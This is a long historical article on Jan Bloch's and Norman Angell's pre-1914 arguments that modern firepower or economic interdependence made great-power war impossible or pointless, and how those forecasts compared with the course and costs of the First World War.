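# Pre-1914 predictions that industrial weapons or economic interdependence would prevent great-power war

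## Europe's great powers before 1914: alliances, weapons and trade

In the quarter-century before the First World War, several European writers argued that war between the great powers had become so ruinous, or so pointless, that no sensible government would start one. Two of them reached a large audience. Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway builder, argued that modern firearms had made decisive victory impossible and that a long war would ruin the states that fought it. Norman Angell, an English journalist, argued that trade and credit had made conquest worthless to the conqueror. War still came in August 1914, and the fighting in the trenches looked much as Bloch had described it. Others have since made similar arguments about nuclear weapons and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

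### The powers and their alliances

A great power was a state able to fight a general European war. The six in 1914 were Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Austria-Hungary and Italy, which was the weakest. None of them had fought another in Europe since 1871, when Prussia and its German allies defeated France and took Alsace and part of Lorraine, though Russia went to war with Turkey in 1877 and Britain fought repeatedly in Africa. Annika Mombauer writes in 1914-1918-Online's *July Crisis 1914* that the powers usually resolved crises among themselves through conferences and mediation, which several times prevented a large war. Yet their governments shared a fear that a major war was bound to come before long.

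By then the six were divided into two groups. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy had formed the Triple Alliance in 1882. France and Russia became allies in 1894, and Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. People called this second group the Triple Entente, from the French word for an understanding, but Browne notes in *Europe in 1914* that the three never signed a joint agreement and that neither of Britain's two agreements bound it to fight in a European war. Italy's tie to the Triple Alliance was also loose. As Cartwright notes in *The Pre-WWI Alliance System*, Italy stayed neutral when the war began and joined the Entente side in 1915.

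On paper the continental armies were nearly equal. A reviewer of Bloch's book in The Spectator of 11 November 1899 gave the Triple Alliance 5,135,000 effective fighting men, against 5,354,000 for France and Russia. The reviewer concluded that neither side could mass enough troops anywhere to be sure of a decisive blow, provided that the partners in each alliance stayed loyal. Kronenbitter (2019), in *Alliance System 1914*, argues that governments took high risks in a crisis because they were unsure whether their allies would stand by them, whereas older histories blamed the rigidity of the blocs for the war.

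### New weapons and the hope that they would end war

Firearms had long changed slowly. Bloch remarked in *Is War Now Impossible?* that the cannon at Trafalgar in 1805 differed comparatively little from those the English had used against the Spanish Armada. The change began with guns that loaded at the breech instead of the muzzle, and Bloch thought it was completed by the magazine rifle, which fires several rounds without reloading. By his figures, an ordinary soldier of the late 1890s could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870. Narrower barrels took lighter cartridges, so a soldier now carried 170 rounds, up from 84 in 1877. The new bullets also flew nearly flat and could hit anybody along the line of fire, while an older rifle's ball flew in a high arc and endangered only the spot where it landed. Smokeless powder removed the smoke that had covered earlier battlefields,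 so marksmen could shoot from a mile away without revealing their position. Artillery had improved even more. A shell that burst into 19 to 30 pieces in 1870 now burst into 240, and a shrapnel round scattered 340 missiles instead of 37. Range-finders saved gunners many wasted shots.

Alfred Nobel, the Swedish inventor of dynamite, also invented ballistite, one of the smokeless powders, and applied for a patent on it in 1887. He was a pacifist too, and saw no contradiction. His relative Peter Nobel (2001), in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize*, repeats a remark that Alfred supposedly made to the Austrian peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner in 1892, "My factories may put an end to war sooner than your congresses." Once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second, he went on, civilised nations would surely dismiss their troops. The wording is hearsay, but his belief that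 terrible weapons deter war is well attested. He also favoured compulsory armistices, and thought the most effective safeguard was joint military action against any nation that broke the peace.

The idea was already familiar from fiction. In his 1871 novel *The Coming Race*, Bulwer Lytton imagined an underground people who discover "vril", a fluid so powerful that a child holding a hollow rod of it can shatter a fortress. Numbers, discipline and military skill no longer matter. Two armies with vril can only destroy each other, so war stops. Lytton took the idea further than most who borrowed it. Because anybody can kill anybody, government by force also becomes impossible, and the large states peacefully break up into small communities, one with just 12,000 families.

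Rudyard Kipling shared this hope. He wrote to W. T. Stead, the London editor who published Bloch in English, that to end war he relied on the invention of a machine that would infallibly kill half the combatants in every battle. When Stead interviewed Bloch, he brought up both Kipling and Lytton. Bloch agreed with them, but expected terrible bloodshed until people had experienced what their weapons could do. He was thinking of Omdurman in the Sudan, where in 1898 British and Egyptian troops with magazine rifles had come close to Kipling's fifty per cent. Bloch thought the survivors would never face such fire again. Deterrence means preventing an act by making people expect to lose more from it than they would gain, so it depends on what they believe beforehand. The characters in Lytton's novel already know what vril does, whereas Bloch thought European armies might have to learn the effects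 of their weapons in battle.

### Jan Bloch

Bloch (1836–1902) came from a poor Jewish family in Radom, in Russian-ruled Poland. He went to Warsaw at fourteen, found work in a bank, converted to Christianity and made a fortune from railways. *Bloch, Jan Gotlib* (Janiak-Jasińska, 2017) records that he presided over the Warsaw Stock Exchange from 1873 to 1885 and wrote well-regarded studies of Russian railways and finance. His railway work also led him to study war. During the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78 he managed rail transport and organised provisions for the troops, and according to Eurozine's *Overcoming war*, he came away believing that soldiers did not understand even the most basic consequences of industrialisation for warfare. He then read the military literature, consulted staff officers of several armies and paid for firing trials himself.

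Bloch's *The Future of War* first appeared as a serial in a Warsaw periodical in 1893 and 1894. The enlarged book, which ran to six volumes and 3,474 pages, came out in Russian in 1898 and in German and French in 1899, and there were also Polish and Dutch editions. English readers got only the last volume, a summary of the conclusions, which Stead published in 1899 with his conversations with Bloch as a preface. Stead, not Bloch, chose the English title, *Is War Now Impossible?* That year Stead also published a conversation with Bloch, *Has War Become Impossible?*, in his monthly *Review of Reviews*.

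Bloch's lectures and pamphlets caused a stir across Europe, and his book helped to bring about the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, which Tsar Nicholas II called in the hope of limiting armaments. According to Eurozine, the Russian military press ignored Bloch's argument and denounced him as a parvenu and a converted Jew. Bloch, however, told Stead that a council of experts had advised the Tsar that the book contained some mistakes but should be given to every staff officer. The Spectator's reviewer accepted that a long and bloody stalemate was the most likely outcome of a great war, but he suspected "some flaw in this chain of thought", since disarmament was the one subject on which the powers at The Hague had been unable to agree at all.

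### Trade, credit and the hope that commerce would end war

While the weapons improved, the economies of the same states became more closely connected, in large part because of steamships and railways. Duncan Weldon describes the scale of the change in *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, his Engelsberg Ideas review of a book by the historian William Mulligan. A steamer took two weeks to cross the Atlantic in the mid-1840s and about one week by the 1880s. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, cut some 4,000 miles from the voyage between Europe and Asia. The world had about 125,000 miles of railway in 1870, over 400,000 in 1900 and more than 620,000 in 1913.

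Money moved as easily as goods. Under the gold standard, each government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold, which kept exchange rates almost constant and made lending abroad much safer. Engelsberg Ideas quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who later recalled that a Londoner of the period, drinking his morning tea in bed, could order the products of nearly every country and invest his savings abroad just as freely. Historians still dispute the exact statistics, but by many measures the world economy was not as integrated again until the 1980s. Countries also depended on each other in industries that mattered in war. Six German-owned factories in Russia made 80 per cent of the chemicals Russia produced, and Berlin depended on British coal almost as heavily as on coal from the German mines in Silesia. This condition, in which states would lose heavily if trade,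 credit or investment between them stopped, is called economic interdependence.

The belief that commerce promotes peace long predates 1914 and did not arise from fear of weapons. Montesquieu gave the classic statement in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), in the book headed *About The Laws in The Relation that they have with Commerce*. He wrote that the natural effect of commerce is to incline nations to peace, because two nations that trade come to depend on each other, one having an interest in buying and the other in selling. This is a modest claim, since a nation inclined to peace may still go to war.

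In a speech at Manchester on 15 January 1846, Richard Cobden, the manufacturer and politician who led the campaign against Britain's duties on imported grain, compared free trade to gravitation (Econlib, *Vol. I, Free Trade, Speech 20*). He said it would draw people together across differences of race, creed and language and unite them "in the bonds of eternal peace". The desire for great empires, and for the armies and navies that served them, would die away. But Cobden said that he had "probably dreamt" this, and he placed the change perhaps a thousand years off, a date that later critics of free-trade pacifism seldom mention.

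The arguments from weapons and from commerce are separate, so one could be wrong and the other right. A weapon like vril would keep the peace even between two states that didn't trade, and Montesquieu's merchants would have reasons for peace even if armies still fought with pikes. Bloch's case drew on both weapons and economics. He was an economist, and he gave even more weight to hunger, debt and revolution than to the rifle. But his economic argument was about the damage a state would suffer by fighting a war, while Angell asked what it would gain by winning.

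### Norman Angell

Norman Angell was the pen-name of Ralph Norman Lane (1872–1967). He was production manager of the continental edition of the *Daily Mail* when he published *The Great Illusion* in 1910. The book became a best-seller. Martin Ceadel's article *Angell, Ralph Norman* (1914-1918-Online, 2015) sums up its main argument with one example: if a German army seized all the gold in the Bank of England, the financial system on which both countries relied would collapse, and Germany would lose a thousand times more than it gained.

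Some of Angell's most useful admirers were British conservatives who hoped that Germans would read his book and stop building battleships. The industrialist Sir Richard Garton set up a foundation to spread Angell's ideas, with support from the former prime minister Arthur Balfour and from Viscount Esher of the Committee of Imperial Defence. In 1912 Angell left newspaper management to promote his ideas full time. He reassured these backers by promising not to cut Britain's defence budget "by a single sovereign" until all sides accepted his thesis. Ceadel finds this promise hard to reconcile with other parts of the book, and calls Angell quick-witted but notably inconsistent. Angell later sat in Parliament for the Labour Party and won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1933.

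### The July Crisis

The July Crisis was the five weeks of diplomacy between an assassination in Sarajevo and the outbreak of general war. Mombauer stresses in 1914-1918-Online that until 23 July the crisis involved almost no one but the leaders in Vienna and Berlin, who kept the other governments uninformed.

- 28 June 1914: Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie. The head of Serbian military intelligence was behind the plot, though the Serbian government had not sanctioned it.
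- 5 July: An Austro-Hungarian envoy, Count Hoyos, arrived in Berlin. Kaiser Wilhelm II promised full support against Serbia even if war with Russia followed. Historians call this promise the "blank cheque".
- 7 July: Ministers in Vienna agreed to provoke a war with Serbia by means of an ultimatum. Only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, dissented.
- 14 July: The ministers settled the terms, which they intended Serbia to refuse. They held the note back until the French president had ended a state visit to Russia, so that the two allies could not plan a reply face to face.
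- 23 July: At six in the evening the Austro-Hungarian envoy in Belgrade delivered the ultimatum, with forty-eight hours to answer.
- 25 July: Serbia accepted almost every demand, and Austria-Hungary broke off relations regardless. Russia decided on preparatory military measures, which began early the next day. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, repeatedly proposed mediation. Berlin gave his proposals half-hearted support and Vienna did not take them up.
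- 28 July: Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia and bombarded Belgrade.
- 30 July: Russia ordered general mobilisation, which meant calling up its reservists and moving its armies to the frontier by railway timetable.
- 1 August: Germany declared war on Russia.
- 2 and 3 August: German troops entered neutral Luxembourg, and Germany declared war on France.
- 4 August: German troops invaded Belgium, also neutral, as their deployment plan required. Britain declared war on Germany.

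Bloch had been dead for twelve years when war broke out in 1914. Angell's campaign for British neutrality began when Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia and lasted eight days. On 10 August he helped found the Union of Democratic Control, which called for a peace without annexations or indemnities, the payments that a victor imposes on a defeated state.

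## Bloch's argument that firepower had made decisive victory impossible

Bloch's forecast, published in the 1890s and tested by the war that began in August 1914, was narrower than the English title of his book suggests. He told Stead that governments could still enter a great war, but that none of them could end it by defeating the enemy's army in the field. He meant a war between France and Germany, or between the two alliances, and excluded colonial expeditions and what he called "frontier brawls". He argued that the new weapons, the size of the armies and the cost would prevent a decisive victory. The argument about weapons and army size does not depend on the argument about cost, and it was the part that soldiers disputed.

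### From the rifle to the trench

Bloch recognized that most shots miss, so faster fire did not make soldiers proportionally deadlier. By his figures, nineteenth-century armies had fired between 8½ and 164 shots for each man they disabled. He therefore based his argument on the number of cartridges each soldier carried. Even if a soldier with 170 cartridges shot no better than the worst of those armies, he would disable one man on average before running out. If the soldiers on both sides did this, both armies would be destroyed.

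The new bullet flew flatter, so careful aim mattered less. At a range of about 650 yards, the rifles of 1870 endangered a standing man over only 30 to 35 yards of the bullet's path. Bloch put the figure for the Austrian Mannlicher at 750 yards, so even a frightened soldier who just held his rifle level might hit somebody. A man could also no longer shelter behind a tree or the comrade in front of him, because the bullet would go through. In trials on dead horses, a 5-millimetre Mauser bullet passed through five carcases at 27 yards and still went through one at 1,870 yards. There was no smoke to give a marksman away, and nobody could hear a single rifle shot beyond about 900 yards, so troops on the march would see men drop without knowing where the fire came from.

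Estimates of the total effect varied widely. Professor Gebler, a small-arms specialist whom Bloch relied on, set the German rifle of 1871 at 100 and scored the French rifle of the 1890s at 433, the German at 474 and a new American one at 1,000. The difference was much smaller in the Chilean civil war of 1891, where companies with modern rifles each disabled 82 of the enemy and companies with old ones disabled 34, a ratio of about 2.4. Bloch still cited that war as support for his own high estimates.

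Bloch's conclusion doesn't depend on the larger figures, though. Better rifles on both sides produce a deadlock because one side can dig. If both armies stood in the open, the rifles would only shorten the battle. According to Bloch, a company with its own tools needed two and a quarter hours to make cover for a firing line 250 paces long. Behind it a defender showed only his head and hands, about an eighth of his height, while the attacker had to rise and cross open ground, through wire and pitfalls. Bloch cited French calculations that an attacker needed eight men for each defender to arrive with equal numbers. He told Stead that "everybody will be entrenched in the next war" and that the spade would matter as much as the rifle.

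### Why the guns would cancel out

Bloch's artillery figures are harder to follow. He told Stead that French artillery was 116 times deadlier than in 1870, but also said in the same conversation that a battery was 12 to 15 times as potent. His book gives still other figures, and they conflict partly because they measure different things.

| Increase since 1870 | What Bloch was comparing |
|---|---|
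| 12 to 15 times | One French gun of 1891: fire five times as effective, two to three times as fast |
| 20 times | The same gun, by a different estimate |
| 40 times | One of the new quick-firing guns, at twice the power of the gun of 1891 |
| 116 times | All French guns together: 20 times the power each, and 4,512 guns instead of 780 |
| 232 times | All French guns together, once the quick-firing type replaced the older one |

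The figure of 116 therefore describes the whole French artillery (20 × 4,512 ÷ 780 ≈ 116), although Bloch did not explain this to Stead. A real discrepancy remains between the first two rows, since Bloch took both estimates for the gun of 1891 from the same French professor, Langlois.

Bloch then multiplied casualties by the increase in firepower. In the war of 1870, artillery fire had disabled 9 per cent of the armies engaged. By his reasoning, guns twenty times as powerful would disable 180 per cent, more men than the armies had. Bloch granted that the result was absurd, but thought it showed only that states had built weapons capable of destroying armies far larger than any they could field. The multiplication fails because troops under heavier fire spread out and dig in, so losses do not rise in proportion to the power of the guns. Bloch had partly made this point himself when he told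 Stead that battles had become less deadly as weapons improved.

A more useful estimate comes from the data of the Prussian general Rohne. If 10,000 men advanced in loose order over 2,200 yards towards a fortified position, the defending artillery would have time to fire 1,450 rounds, scattering 275,000 bullets and fragments. Fewer than 4% of these, 10,330, would hit someone, but that is still an average of more than one hit per attacker.

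Bloch accepted the common view that infantry could not take a fortified position without artillery support, so he had to show that this support would fail. He argued that the two sides would have guns of similar number and quality, and that a battle would open with an artillery duel. Either the attacker's batteries, which had less protection, would lose the duel, or both sides' batteries would be destroyed. Sharpshooters would finish off any that survived. Using Rohne's figures, Bloch reckoned that a hundred sharpshooters could silence a battery in 2.4 minutes from 880 yards and in 22 minutes from 1,650 yards. The attacking infantry would then have to face the trenches without artillery support.

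### A hundred men in a trench

Bloch told Stead that 100 men in a trench could put out of action 336 of 400 attackers who had to cross 300 yards of ground swept by the defenders' fire. The remaining 64 would then face 100 men under cover. In a variant taken from the Russian general Skugarevski, the attackers start 225 paces away and 74 of them reach the trench.

In the first version each defender hits 3.36 men. If the attackers need two or three minutes to cross and a defender fires ten aimed shots a minute, he fires 20 to 30 rounds, of which 11 to 17 per cent must hit. Bloch's own figures for the century range from 8½ to 164 shots for each man disabled, a hit rate of 12 per cent at best and 0.6 per cent at worst. His example therefore requires every man in the trench to shoot about as well as the best troops on record, or better. That is possible at short range with a flat-shooting rifle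 and a parapet to rest it on, but only if the defenders can keep their heads above the parapet to aim.

Suppose the attacker's shells stop four in five of the defenders' rifles from firing, by killing the men or keeping them at the bottom of the trench. The remaining 20 rifles, at 3.36 hits each, bring down about 67 attackers, and 333 reach the trench, so the assault succeeds easily. Even if the shells stop only half the rifles, 168 attackers fall and 232 get across, more than twice the garrison. The calculation is crude because it assumes a fixed number of hits per rifle. But the rifle, the trench and the width of the ground are the same in every case, and the result depends on how many defenders are shooting when the infantry advance. Bloch's impassable fire-zone therefore rests less on the magazine rifle than on his belief that the opposing artillery would destroy each other.

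### Armies too large to win

Bloch borrowed his picture of the whole battlefield from a French captain named Nigote. The guns open fire at about 6,000 metres and wreck each other's batteries. The infantry of both sides advance and send battalion after battalion into the firing line, but they are always separated by a belt a thousand paces wide in which nobody can survive for a moment. Half the men fall, and neither side wins. Bloch admitted that this was a work of imagination. One part of it also fits Bloch's own account poorly, since Nigote has one side's artillery silence the other's and turn on the enemy infantry, yet still nobody crosses the belt.

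Generals had traditionally dealt with a strong front by going round it or bringing more men, but Bloch thought both methods would fail. A small force in a trench could hold off a much larger one until reinforcements came, and railways would bring them quickly. He cited German manoeuvres of 1894 in East Prussia, in which one division held out against an army corps until a second division arrived from a day's march away. A beaten army would fall back to the next line of earthworks and begin again. Fortresses covered the frontiers, and Bloch quoted a French estimate that besieging one modern fortress would take 120 days.

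Bloch also doubted that anybody could direct or feed the huge armies of a future war. The German armies in France in 1870 had never exceeded half a million men, whereas a war between the two alliances would put some ten million under arms. More than half of the French and German troops would be reservists fresh from farms and factories, and French doctors expected 100,000 men to be in hospital after two weeks of marching, before any fighting. The troops would have to spread out to survive the fire, which would make them even harder to control.

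Bloch expected officers to die at a higher rate than their men, because they had to move about while the men lay in cover, and because continental armies trained sharpshooters to pick them off. By his figures, 23 per cent of officers in the Chilean war were dead by the end, against 13 per cent of the men. He expected most officers in a European war to fall within weeks, and he thought an army without officers soon turned into a frightened mob.

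Bloch concluded that commanders would at first attack in the old way, causing worse slaughter than in any earlier war. They would then be unable to get troops to carry an attack through. The two armies would face each other from trenches, neither able to win decisively, until hunger and bankruptcy at home ended the war.

### What soldiers replied

General Mikhail Dragomirov, a Russian veteran, condemned Bloch's chapter on the bayonet because he believed cold steel would always settle a battle in the end. Bloch answered that such weapons had caused only about one per cent of German deaths in the war of 1870–71, and he doubted that soldiers would get within a hundred yards of each other in future. Dragomirov had a stronger case for night attacks. At Gorni Dubnyak in Bulgaria, in October 1877, Russian troops lost heavily in a daylight assault on Turkish redoubts, lay close to the trenches until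 dark, and then rushed them with few losses. Bloch recorded this success but pointed out that armies now had illuminating shells and electric searchlights, and that troops in the dark might panic or fire on their own side.

Other military writers disputed Bloch's calculations. Some said that attackers could use woods and hollows, which real ground has and a rifle range does not. Bloch replied that observers in balloons would find the attackers and shells would drive them out. Others said that frightened men shoot badly, and he replied that a man with his rifle on a parapet need only hold it level. He had the most trouble answering those who accepted the losses, arguing that infantry had borne terrible casualties in 1870 and that what counted was victory. Bloch could only guess that modern armies would not stand such losses because they consisted of peace-loving citizens.

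The Prussian general Janson went further and outlined a method of attack. The attacker should first concentrate more artillery than the defender had. Small parties should then enter the fire-zone by night and dig in, and the assault should follow the next day, once the attacker's rifles had weakened the defence. Janson conceded that this would work only if the defenders were already disorganised, and Bloch considered that concession fatal to the plan. But Bloch's only answer to the artillery step was his assumption that both sides would have about the same number of guns.

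War in South Africa soon provided new evidence. The Boers had magazine rifles and smokeless powder, and they dug trenches. The British eventually won at Paardeberg in February 1900, but Kitchener's troops suffered heavily from Boers in trenches that the British had failed to locate beforehand, according to the Western Front Association's *From Boer War to World War*. In the summer of 1901 Bloch presented his case to British officers at the Royal United Service Institution in London. The historian T. H. E. Travers, who studied their reaction in *Technology, Tactics, and Morale* (1979), found that British officers understood that fire had become deadlier, and that many looked for the remedy in morale, discipline and the will to attack.

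The Timaru Herald's *The Corruption of Our Army* (1901) summarised an article whose writer accused Bloch of destroying the British army "as a fighting machine". The writer claimed that the troops in South Africa had read Bloch's account of terrible fire, so they took cover to avoid losses and never won a decisive victory. The writer thought an army should train its men to bear losses, whether heavy or light. In *Tactical Training in the British Army*, "Outsider" (1901) argued more moderately that new firearms changed how armies should apply "unchanging tactical principles", and that students of war too often treated the latest campaign as a model to copy. The British learned from the Boers to improve their marksmanship, spread their infantry out and use cover, and these reforms served them well in 1914.

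The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 then seemed to disprove Bloch's argument. Japanese infantry captured trenches defended by barbed wire and machine guns, and Japan won the war. According to Roads to the Great War (2020), armies took this as proof that superior morale could overcome firepower, a doctrine that had weakened after the Boer War. In *Men against Fire* (1984), the historian Michael Howard quotes the British general Altham, who concluded that "no duty, however difficult, should be regarded as impossible by well-trained infantry".

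This reading was understandable, since the attackers had won, but it credited the wrong cause. At Port Arthur the Japanese suffered tens of thousands of casualties over five months, and they took the hill overlooking the harbour only after bringing up 11-inch howitzers. Courage was necessary, but assaults had failed without the heavy guns.

### The forecast and the war of 1914–18

The opening of the war only partly matched Bloch's predictions. He thought Germany could invade France directly only by attacking the fortress line or forcing the gaps that the French had left in it. The German army went through Belgium instead and came within about thirty miles of Paris before the French and British drove it back at the Marne. In the east, at the end of August, German forces surrounded a Russian army at Tannenberg and took about 90,000 prisoners. Bloch had ruled out victories of that kind, although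 Russia fought on for three more years. The early slaughter he had predicted did occur, with about 27,000 French soldiers killed on 22 August alone.

The deadlock Bloch predicted arrived within three months. *The Great War* (2016) describes how railways carried millions of men and their supplies to the front, where they stuck because modern weapons forced any attacker to dig in at once. By the end of 1914 the trenches ran for some 450 miles from the North Sea to Switzerland. Over the next three years neither side's attacks moved that line more than a few miles at a time, and its largest movement was a voluntary German withdrawal in early 1917. On the Somme in 1916 the British and French attacked for four and a half months and gained six or seven miles at the deepest point. The two sides together had more than a million men killed, wounded or missing there. Few professional soldiers had come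 as close to forecasting this. Bloch was also right that cavalry would play a small part in the west, and that local successes would come to nothing because the defender's reserves arrived by train while the attacker's advanced on foot.

Bloch was wrong to expect that rifle fire would go on causing the great majority of casualties. In a British sample of more than 200,000 wounded men, shells and mortar bombs caused about 59 per cent of wounds and bullets from rifles and machine guns 39 per cent. The bayonet caused only 0.3 per cent, so Dragomirov was wrong about cold steel. Bloch also paid little attention to the machine gun. He told Stead that the magazine rifle, not the Maxim, had decided the battle of Omdurman, but by 1916 a few machine-gunners could do what he had expected of a hundred riflemen. The 3-millimetre rifle that he thought would probably be the gun of the future, forty times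 as effective as the rifle of 1870, never came into service, and the deadlock set in without it.

Stead predicted the ammunition shortages better than Bloch did. He objected that such rapid fire would empty the magazines, and Bloch answered, "Of powder and shot there is always plenty." France went to war with about 1,300 shells for each of its main field guns, and within two months the army was close to running out. Britain's shell shortage became a scandal in May 1915 and helped to bring down the Liberal government. But Stead was wrong to expect that armies would return to the bayonet once their cartridges ran out. Governments converted factories to make shells, and by 1916 the armies had more of them than either man had imagined.

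Bloch's predictions about soldiers were also only partly right. Officers died at a higher rate than their men, as he expected. By a common estimate, about 17 per cent of British officers died, against 12 per cent of other ranks. But armies promoted replacements from the ranks and did not dissolve into mobs. Bloch expected disease to kill several times as many men as battle, but on the Western Front battle killed far more. His evidence for this was already weak. He told Stead that four times as many men had died of sickness as in battle in the war of 1870–71, but a table in his own book gives the German army 30,491 deaths from wounds and 14,259 from sickness. His largest error about soldiers was to underestimate their endurance. He thought one or two massacres would end all attempts to attack, but conscripts kept attacking for years. In the spring of 1917, soldiers in about half of the French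 army's divisions mutinied, and many of them refused to make further attacks but agreed to hold their trenches. This was close to what Bloch had predicted, but it came almost three years into the war.

The deadlock was not permanent, because Bloch's hundred men in a trench could stop an attack only while they were able to fire. Before the Somme, British guns fired about 1.5 million shells in a week to destroy the German defences. Many of the defenders survived in deep dugouts, and when the shelling moved on they climbed out and manned their machine guns. On 1 July 1916 the British attacked across the kind of fire-zone Bloch had described and suffered 57,470 casualties, including 19,240 dead. That same morning, at the southern end of the battlefield, where the French had many more heavy guns for each mile of front, the attackers took nearly all their objectives.

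The guns did not destroy each other as Bloch had expected, because both sides moved them behind hills and woods, out of sight of sharpshooters, and aimed them by map and telephone. The number of guns grew, and gunners stopped trying to demolish the trenches. Instead they tried to keep the defenders' heads down for the few minutes that the infantry needed to cross no man's land. A curtain of shells moved forward just ahead of the attackers, while other guns fired on the enemy's batteries, which specialists had located by the sound and flash of their firing. In the worked example, the guns no longer had to kill a hundred riflemen, only to silence most of them until the attackers reached the parapet.

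On the Eastern Front, where the line was longer and the defences thinner, German and Austro-Hungarian armies broke through as early as May 1915 and drove the Russians back about 300 miles. The deadlock in the west broke in 1918. In an offensive that began on 21 March, German troops advanced about forty miles in two weeks before they outran their guns and supplies. On 8 August, near Amiens, the British and their allies attacked with about 2,000 guns and 500 tanks. They had located nearly all the German batteries beforehand, and some of their troops advanced eight miles in a day. Over the next three months the Allies broke through the strongest German lines and took more than 350,000 prisoners.

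The battles of 1918 do not entirely refute Bloch. Germany had already lost many of its best troops in the spring, its people were short of food, and American soldiers were arriving by the hundred thousand. Attrition, which means deciding a war by wearing down the enemy's men, food, money and will, had helped make the Allied victories possible, and it is hard to say how the same battles would have gone against the German army of 1916. That army was also still on Belgian and French soil at the armistice of 11 November, but it was retreating along the whole front, and its commanders had told their government six weeks earlier that they could not win.

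## Bloch's argument that a long war would ruin the states that fought it

Bloch forecast economic ruin as well as military deadlock, and he gave the economic forecast more weight. Pieczewski (2016), in *John Bloch's The Future of War*, therefore describes his position as a pacifism based on economics. In the second year of the First World War, when trench warfare had confirmed much of Bloch's military forecast, a British observer asked in *Science and the Great War* whether famine, national bankruptcy and the break-up of society would follow as well.

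### From stalemate to revolution

Bloch's argument starts from the premise that the next war would last at least two years, a view he took from Moltke, the Prussian general who had beaten France in 1870. More people expected a long war than historians once thought. 1914-1918-online's *Economic planning before 1914* reports that many soldiers doubted a war would end within months. Bloch went further than most of them by asking what a country would live on during such a war.

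Bloch said that by the 1890s only Russia and Austria-Hungary still grew their own food, as each country had a century earlier. In 1895 Germany's own harvest would have left it without bread for 102 days, and it imported most of the missing grain from Russia, its likely enemy. Stead objected that neutral countries had grain to sell. Bloch answered that the ships might not get through, and that Germany at war would lose the industrial earnings that paid for its imports.

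Mobilisation would then make the shortage worse. It would take at least half the able-bodied workers off German farms, where people in some districts already worked fifteen hours a day, seven days a week, until the harvest was in. It would also tie up the railways that carried food to the industrial towns.

Bloch put the cost of keeping one soldier in the field at eight shillings a day. For the ten million men of the five continental powers, this came to roughly £4 million a day, or £1,460 million a year. He told Stead that all of Europe's wars from Waterloo to 1878 had cost £1,250 million. The comparison is a little loose, because the total in his book, £1,221 million, covers only five wars between 1853 and 1878. *Vast Expense of a European War*, a 1903 newspaper report, credited him with a higher forecast of over £1,700 million for a year's fighting.

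Bloch argued that governments could not borrow such sums in the ordinary way, because the outbreak of war would cut the price of bonds and shares by 25 to 50 per cent, and few people lend willingly in a falling market. Governments would have to impose forced loans on their citizens and print paper money that nobody could exchange for gold. Prices would then rise, taking the cost of each soldier from eight shillings to nearly twenty.

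Bloch's argument ended with the risk of political unrest. He noted that the districts that grew the least food had the most socialists, and he asked how long people in Paris or Berlin would tolerate doubled food prices while industry stood still. He thought modern Europeans were more nervous than their forefathers and less able to endure hardship. He also wondered what would happen to an alliance's joint plans if unrest at home forced one member to stop fighting.

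According to Bloch, only one European government had ever tried to study these problems. A French minister, Burdeau, appointed a committee of economists to find out how the population would get its bread in wartime. The army objected, and the inquiry stopped.

### What the war cost and how states paid for it

Bloch's cost forecast was too low. Broadberry and Harrison (2005), in *The Economics of World War I*, reprint the economist E. L. Bogart's 1920 estimates, which put the war's cost to Bloch's five powers at about $118 billion, or some $28 billion a year. Bloch had forecast about $7 billion a year at the pre-war exchange rate. Inflation explains much of the gap, and Broadberry and Harrison criticise Bogart for adding sums from years with different price levels. They prefer to measure government spending as a share of national income. The table gives their figures and shows output for 1917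 because their Russian series ends in that year.

| State | Output in 1917 (1913 = 100) | Highest share of national income spent by government | Military deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 105 | 64% (1916) | 715,000 |
| France | 81 | 54% (1918) | 1,327,000 |
| Germany | 82 | 59% (1917) | 2,037,000 |
| Austria-Hungary | 75 (Austria only) | about 33% (military spending only) | 1,100,000 |
| Russia | 68 | no figure | 1,811,000 |
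| United States | 113 | 17% (1918) | 114,000 |

Bloch compared the cost of a war with the normal revenues of states and asked how they would cover the difference. The British, French and German governments each spent 10 per cent of national income or less in 1913 and more than 40 per cent in 1915. A government can raise its spending this much because most of what it spends at home on a war goes to its own citizens as pay, wages and profits, which it can tax or borrow back. The firmer limits are on men, food, coal and steel, and on whatever the country has to buy abroad.

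Several of his financial predictions came true. The main stock exchanges closed in the panic of 1914, and the continental powers stopped exchanging notes for gold. Leaving gold was less of a shock than he supposed, because people in France, Germany and Russia had expected it to happen in a war, according to 1914-1918-online. The price of British government bonds had fallen by about a quarter by 1917, the low end of the range Bloch predicted. Lending continued, because a lower price gives the buyer a higher return. A bond that pays £2 10s. a year yields 3.3 per cent at £75 and 4.5 per cent at £55. Governments offered about 5 per cent on new loans and appealed to patriotism, and Germany alone sold nine war loans for nearly 100 billion marks.

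Britain also raised its standard rate of income tax from about 6 to 30 per cent, and taxes covered perhaps a quarter of its war spending. The continental governments taxed less and printed more money. By 1918 wholesale prices had more than doubled in Britain and Germany and more than tripled in France, and the cost of living in Austria had risen more than tenfold. Bloch's predicted rise from eight shillings to twenty was about right for the western powers. Inflation did not end the war, but it shifted much of the cost onto people with savings and fixed incomes.

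Britain and France's difficulty in paying for imports came closest to the crisis Bloch had described. They bought food and munitions in the United States on credit, and in October 1916 the British chancellor warned that by June 1917 the American president might be able to dictate terms. The United States entered the war in April 1917, and by Bogart's figures it lent its partners about $9.5 billion. Without that money, the Entente might well have had to cut back its war effort that year.

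Labour was less scarce than Bloch had assumed, because he had counted mainly the men who left. Well over a million more British women took paid work, French and German wives ran the family farms, and Germany put hundreds of thousands of prisoners of war into the fields. Bloch had also allowed nearly £200,000 a day for soldiers' families. Governments did pay such allowances, and although he listed them only as a cost, they also helped those families hold out.

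### Why countries that grew their own food went hungry

Bloch predicted that no statesman would begin a great war before the harvest was in. Austria-Hungary had soldiers on harvest leave in July 1914, which was one reason its ultimatum came so late. But Germany mobilised on 1 August with much of its grain still in the fields.

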